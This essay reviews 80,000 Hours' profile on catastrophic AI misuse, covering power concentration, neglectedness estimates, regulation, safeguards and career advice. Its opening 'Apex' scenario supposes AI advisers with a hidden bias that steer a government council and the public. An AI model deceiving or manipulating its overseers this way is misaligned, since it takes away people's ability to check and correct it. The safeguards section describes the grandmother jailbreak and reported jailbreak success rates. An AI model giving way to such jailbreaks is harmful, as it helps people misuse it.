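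By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with a rival, Paradox AI. The combined company would have 60% of the computing power for American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would bring economic collapse and a Chinese lead. These models run on Apex's technology and have a bias towards Apex that less advanced systems can't detect. Members of the public who ask their own AI advisers, mostly weaker products of the same two companies, hear that the merger is good for the country, and the president's proposal fails.

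By 2035, the American economy has tripled while others have stagnated. The executives' AI systems write most of the council's proposals, assess the options and select the information other members receive. The executives could seize power openly but don't need to.

This ending depends on the government bringing all the companies under one council and letting Apex supply the tools that the council uses to judge Apex. The fast progress in 2029 isn't enough by itself, because Apex's competitors catch up within months. The bias also has to stay hidden for years, even though, until the merger, Paradox would have the skill and a motive to look for it. If the council had bought its advisers from two independent companies, or had let outsiders with equally good AI inspect them, the story could have stopped in 2032. Mass unemployment matters less to the council's capture, but it would leave the public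 with little power to reverse it, since people without jobs can't strike.

Current evidence doesn't favour a lasting lead by one company. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and that Google was the closest it had been since February. The ranking covers only models Epoch could test. Hadshar also worries that a small lead might grow quickly once AI can automate AI research. She accepts that this may not happen and that power could stay distributed.

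On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Zershaaneh Qureshi raised the objection to Hadshar that armed forces adopt new technology slowly. Hadshar replied that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years, and that a military that moved slowly and then rushed would have no habit of careful checking. She added that a coup may need very few soldiers. Her profile gives examples, including the ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, but it also says that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. The objection is fairly strong against a military coup in such a country, but it doesn't apply to the Apex scenario, in which nobody uses force.

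Qureshi also asked why governments wouldn't share out the new wealth. Hadshar expects they would share some of it, at least within rich countries. She worries that people who live on state payments can no longer withhold their labour, so they depend on the government's goodwill. But pensioners already live partly on state payments, and they vote in large numbers. Hadshar answers objections like this by saying that elections might continue while AI companies shaped the choice of candidates and what voters believed.

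Norway is the best counterexample, because it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. Hadshar agrees that its strong institutions may explain this. But she estimates that oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. She thinks AI could eventually provide nearly all of a government's revenue. There are too few oil states to show which explanation is right, but the comparison gives a reason to doubt that institutions that survived a moderate change would survive a much larger one.

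### Restricting or sharing access

The two profiles give conflicting advice on who should have the best AI. 80,000 Hours suggests limiting the most dangerous abilities to vetted users to prevent misuse, but sharing powerful AI among many groups to prevent power grabs. It warns that sharing has risks too. Restricting access keeps weapons from terrorists but leaves power with the vetted users and whoever chooses them. Releasing model weights openly spreads that power but gives terrorists access to the weapons.

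Hadshar accepts that catastrophic misuse would be much less likely if only one group had dangerous capabilities. As a compromise, she proposes sharing the best AI widely when that is safe and otherwise giving it to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. In the Apex scenario, this would have let someone outside the company inspect its systems without helping a terrorist. She also favours tighter security at AI companies. This would concentrate power somewhat by slowing the spread of AI, but it would also make secret loyalties harder to plant, which she thinks matters more.

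The conflict is smaller for some abilities than for others. A company can refuse to help with dangerous virology while it sells almost everything else, and Apex's executives didn't need virology. Hacking is a harder case because it appears in both profiles. A terrorist might use it to steal information for a bioweapon, and a company or government far ahead of everyone else might use it to take over military AI systems. If only a few organisations have the best hacking models, terrorists have to wait, but those few gain an advantage over everyone else. Open-weight models are currently six to seven months behind, so neither effect lasts long.

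## How the problem is rated, what work is recommended and how the profile was received

80,000 Hours compares problems by asking how much good one more person would do by working on each of them. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the question into three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Solvability is the share of the problem they could expect to solve by doubling the effort they put in. Neglectedness depends on how much effort already goes into it, because one more person makes a bigger difference to a small field. As a formula:

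(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

The middle terms cancel, so the split is useful only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The charity scores each factor so that two extra points mean a tenfold difference, then adds the scores. If two problems differ by 4 points or more, it is reasonably confident that the higher-scoring one is better to work on. It considers a gap of 3 or less to be close.

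80,000 Hours doesn't explicitly apply this scoring to misuse, and the profile gives no probability of catastrophe, so it's hard to estimate even roughly how large the problem is. On the charity's scale, eliminating a 0.1% risk of extinction earns 12 points and eliminating a 10% risk earns 16. Someone who thinks the risk from misuse is somewhere in that range therefore has 4 points of uncertainty before considering the other two factors, neglectedness and solvability.

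### An "emerging priority"

In September 2026 the site menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed misuse under "emerging priorities", along with space governance and the moral status of digital minds. 80,000 Hours uses this label for issues that are more speculative now but could become critical as AI develops. The menu places these below its "core problems", which include climate change and factory farming. In the charity's career guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* lists loss of control, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics as the top three problems, "nearly tied", and misuse is not among them.

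This position seems low for something that might kill everyone, but other problems on the list cover much of the same danger. Bioweapons, the form of misuse that worries the charity most, also fall under engineered pandemics, which is in the top three. Arms races overlap with great power conflict, another core problem. The rest of the misuse profile is mainly about cyberattacks and technologies nobody has invented, which "speculative" describes fairly. The label shouldn't be read as a low rating for pandemics created with AI.

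### How many people work on it

The charity's estimates of how many people work on AI risk have grown. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* gave about 400 in January 2023, with a plausible range from 200 to 1,000. By February 2026, 80,000 Hours put the number working on the most important challenges from AI at "only a few thousand". In its career guide, 80,000 Hours tells readers they could be among the first 10,000, and estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, which aim to prevent loss of control.

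None of these figures is for misuse. When a reader asked Todd for numbers by type of risk, including misuse, he said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates that were still unpublished. He was confident that thousands of people worked on misalignment, more than the guide's figure, and thought many other risks got less attention.

For biology there is a separate count. *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk*, a forum post by a grantmaker at the funder Coefficient Giving, puts the number of people whose full-time job is reducing existential biological risk at about 160. The count leaves out people for whom biosecurity is only part of the job. Misuse could look crowded or nearly empty, depending on which field it belongs to:

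| Field | People | Increase from one more person | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI risks, at most | 10,000 | 0.01% | 4 |
| Alignment and control | 1,000 | 0.1% | 6 |
| Existential biological risk | 160 | 0.6% | 7.6 |
| Policy on mirror bacteria | 10 | 10% | 10 |

One more person adds about 60 times as much, proportionally, to a field of 160 as to a field of 10,000, but this does not make working on misuse 60 times as valuable as working on AI risk in general. The charity warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, and that scale and neglectedness have to describe the same problem. An estimate that uses the figure of 160 must therefore count only the biological part of the danger.

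In *Ajeya's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ajeya gives figures that can be used for such a comparison. She puts existential risk from AI at roughly 20–30% and from biology at 1–3%, but still thinks that a number of generalists should probably move from AI safety to biosecurity. Taking the middle of each range, AI is about 12 times as large a problem. Where an extra person does more good also depends on how many people already work on each problem, and those headcounts are uncertain enough to reverse the answer. If the two problems are equally solvable and 10,000 people work on AI, an extra person does about five times as much good in biosecurity. With 3,000 people on AI, the advantage falls to one and a half times, and with 1,000, an extra person does more good in AI safety.

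Biosecurity is also the less neglected field by total spending, which the career guide puts at up to $10 billion a year for preventing the worst pandemics and up to $1 billion for AI alignment and control. In its framework, the charity recommends using whichever measure makes a problem look less neglected. But the guide adds that probably less than $100 million of the pandemic money goes to the efforts most likely to help in the worst cases. By that figure, biosecurity is again the more neglected field.

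The estimate of biological risk is also open to dispute. Someone replied to Ajeya that there was little evidence for an existential risk from biology, and that people rarely explained what they feared. The example given in response was mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that immune systems might not recognise. A commenter on *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, another forum post, thought secrecy might be partly responsible. People who study the worst biological threats avoid describing them in case they give somebody ideas, which makes it harder to persuade and recruit outsiders.

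The neglectedness criterion also suits some kinds of work better than others. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* assumes that if one of two similar problems gets ten times the resources, progress on it is roughly ten times harder. This fits a stockpile of masks, since the first masks go to the people who need them most. It fits a ban on mirror bacteria less well, because a ban gives limited protection until every capable country has joined, so the last people to work on it might matter as much as the first.

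### Laws and treaties

The profile's third premise is that safeguards will lag behind weapons. 80,000 Hours thinks people can prevent this without stopping AI development and suggests five kinds of policy.

Liability would make AI developers pay for foreseeable harm, which gives them a reason to prevent it. But no company could pay for a catastrophe. COVID-19 did more than $10 trillion of economic damage, by the career guide's figures, and a company liable for something worse would go bankrupt. Liability should work better for smaller harms, or if the law also required insurance. In August 2024, California's legislature passed a liability bill, SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers of the largest models over catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law that mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and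 report serious incidents.

Under licensing, a government would check a powerful model's safeguards before its release, much as it does with nuclear technology. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require them to get a licence.

Export controls limit who can buy advanced chips. The US already restricts sales to China, yet the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind. That leaves little time to build defences, though the gap might have been wider or narrower with different controls.

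80,000 Hours also proposes treaties, with an international body to monitor them as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear programmes. Monitoring the development of new models is more practical than monitoring their use. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, points out that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and that they would need tens of billions of dollars' worth of extremely complex machines. Inspectors could find these machines more easily than they could find someone using a downloaded model.

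A narrower agreement, covering only mirror bacteria, may be easier to reach. Scientists now broadly agree that nobody should build them, and UN agencies and national governments are discussing the risk. The grantmaker at Coefficient Giving wants every country able to make the bacteria to have binding restrictions by the end of 2028, which would be an unusual case of regulating a weapon before it exists.

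Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, takes AI-assisted bioweapons seriously but has argued on the charity's podcast against regulating early, because nobody yet knows what form advanced AI will take and a law written now could fix mistaken assumptions in place for years. This is a good objection to detailed licensing rules, which would have to define a dangerous model in advance. It is weaker against a ban on mirror bacteria or a duty to screen DNA orders, because neither depends on how AI develops. Waiting for better evidence is also especially risky here, because that evidence might come from a pandemic.

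### Technical safeguards

The most familiar technical safeguard is training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Users can get round refusals by jailbreaking, such as asking ChatGPT to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story about her work in a napalm factory. Companies have since dealt with tricks that crude, but 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 paper in which human testers got through the defences of leading models every time, and automated attacks usually worked in about 90% of cases. The guide also says the latest models would already help a non-specialist build a bioweapon, a more confident claim than the mixed results on uplift justify.

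Access controls limit the most dangerous abilities to vetted users. This was mostly a proposal when 80,000 Hours published the profile, but Anthropic now does it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity, such as vaccine laboratories, can apply for Mythos to get help that isn't available through Fable.

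The arrangement still depends on Anthropic choosing the right organisations, on those organisations' staff being trustworthy, and on nobody stealing the model, since a thief could remove the safeguards. It protects the public only until open-weight models catch up.

Monitoring would use AI to look for signs of weapons development in scientific papers, purchases and laboratory activity. It might catch someone who never asked a chatbot anything suspicious. But most purchases of laboratory equipment are innocent, so even a fairly accurate system could produce far more false alarms than real cases. A government could also use the system against its opponents, one of the dangers described in the charity's separate profile on power.

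DNA screening would stop some attackers even if every AI model were open. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order the DNA, and the company that makes it can check the order against known threats. In 2006 *The Guardian* bought segments of smallpox DNA by post to show how loose the controls were. An AI-designed sequence that resembles no known pathogen might get past screening.

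Nobody knows how well these safeguards work. *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk* reports that occasional audits have found worrying holes, but almost nobody works full-time on testing DNA companies and AI developers by trying to get past their defences. It calls for a permanent team doing this by mid-2027. That would be cheap compared with most of the remedies above and would show which of them deserve more money.

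### Preparing for an attack

All nine of the profile's remedies are mainly about stopping people from making or using weapons. None of them covers surviving an attack. This is a serious omission because protective equipment is the best answer to the worry that weapons will develop too fast. A vaccine can't be developed until the virus is known, but a good mask works even against a new virus, so a government can buy masks years in advance, however quickly AI designs new viruses.

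The charity's career guide also recommends stockpiling masks, cleaning indoor air with ultraviolet light, and regularly sequencing genetic material in waste water to spot anything growing exponentially. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker wants at least three countries, with a combined population of 500 million, to have a six-month supply of effective masks for all critical workers by the end of 2027, and expects such projects to be more reliable than most attempts at prevention.

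Mirror bacteria would be harder to survive, because they might persist in soil, water and outdoor air. People would need clean rooms at home, possibly for months. The aim is to write instructions that an untrained household could use to cut the particles in a bedroom a thousandfold. In early tests, tape and towels cut them about thirtyfold.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this general approach in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think that restrictions on access to AI are hard to enforce and concentrate power, and that governments should put resilience first. Defences close to the target work whichever model the attacker used, and the short lead of closed models over open ones strengthens the case for them.

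But resilience has to exist before the attack, and most of the stockpiles don't exist. A bank can improve its defences after losing money to a new kind of fraud, but the first engineered pandemic could kill millions. Restricting access for even a few months is worthwhile if governments use the time to prepare. So the third premise is true in 2026, but for many pathogens the lag comes from a failure to buy and test things people already know how to make.

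### Career advice

The profile has little career advice but links to two career reviews, one on AI governance and policy and one on technical AI safety research. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved governance above technical research in its career ranking. It had seen more jobs in governance, more technical experts choosing it, and more industry lobbying against rules to reduce risk. It also thought technical breakthroughs would need policy support, since some companies might not use them otherwise.

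One of the charity's reasons was that good governance can reduce misuse as well as loss of control, and it thought it plausible, though very uncertain, that dangers other than misalignment made up most of the risk. This is still a good reason. Another was that governments seemed more willing to act than they had a few years earlier, though the veto in California a month later was a setback.

The charity's AI careers page has more options, including security work, running for office, communications and helping Chinese organisations make AI safer. Security is especially relevant to misuse because the profile lists stolen models among the dangers. The site also has a career review on pandemic prevention and biosecurity, but oddly the misuse profile doesn't refer readers to it. The career guide says the field most needs engineers and people who can build organisations, for work such as making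 cheaper protective equipment, so readers needn't be biologists.

For people starting out, the careers page suggests spending 20 to 200 hours learning about AI and talking to people in the field, then applying for jobs, though most will first need one to three years to build skills. The charity's scoring system allows up to 4 points for personal fit, which represents a hundredfold difference. This is larger than the sixtyfold difference in size between the fields of 160 and 10,000 people, so a talented lawyer who isn't interested in working on masks should probably choose policy.

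Jobs at AI companies are more controversial. 80,000 Hours surveyed experts about them and found a lot of disagreement, even among people with similar views of the risks. It thinks roles in safety research, security and some kinds of governance are much more likely to do good than roles that mainly speed up AI. It worries that most jobs at these companies bring powerful AI closer before the safeguards are ready, and it advises people to avoid some of these jobs.

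The case for taking the right job at an AI company is fairly strong for misuse, because only the companies can build refusals and access controls into their own models. But if a company develops AI faster, everyone else has less time to prepare. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies. This criticism is aimed at the movement as a whole rather than the misuse profile, but it is relevant to anyone who takes such a job.

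### Reception

Hardly anyone has publicly discussed the misuse profile, whereas the charity's profile on power concentration prompted a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Small Wars Journal* reprinted the charity's list of problems in January 2026 without naming misuse. Forum arguments about biosecurity concern the same danger, but they address how many people should work on it and whether it could cause extinction, not the profile's reasoning.

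The profile may have attracted little attention because it is short and the site covers most of its subject elsewhere. This lack of attention is not evidence that experts accept or reject the argument.
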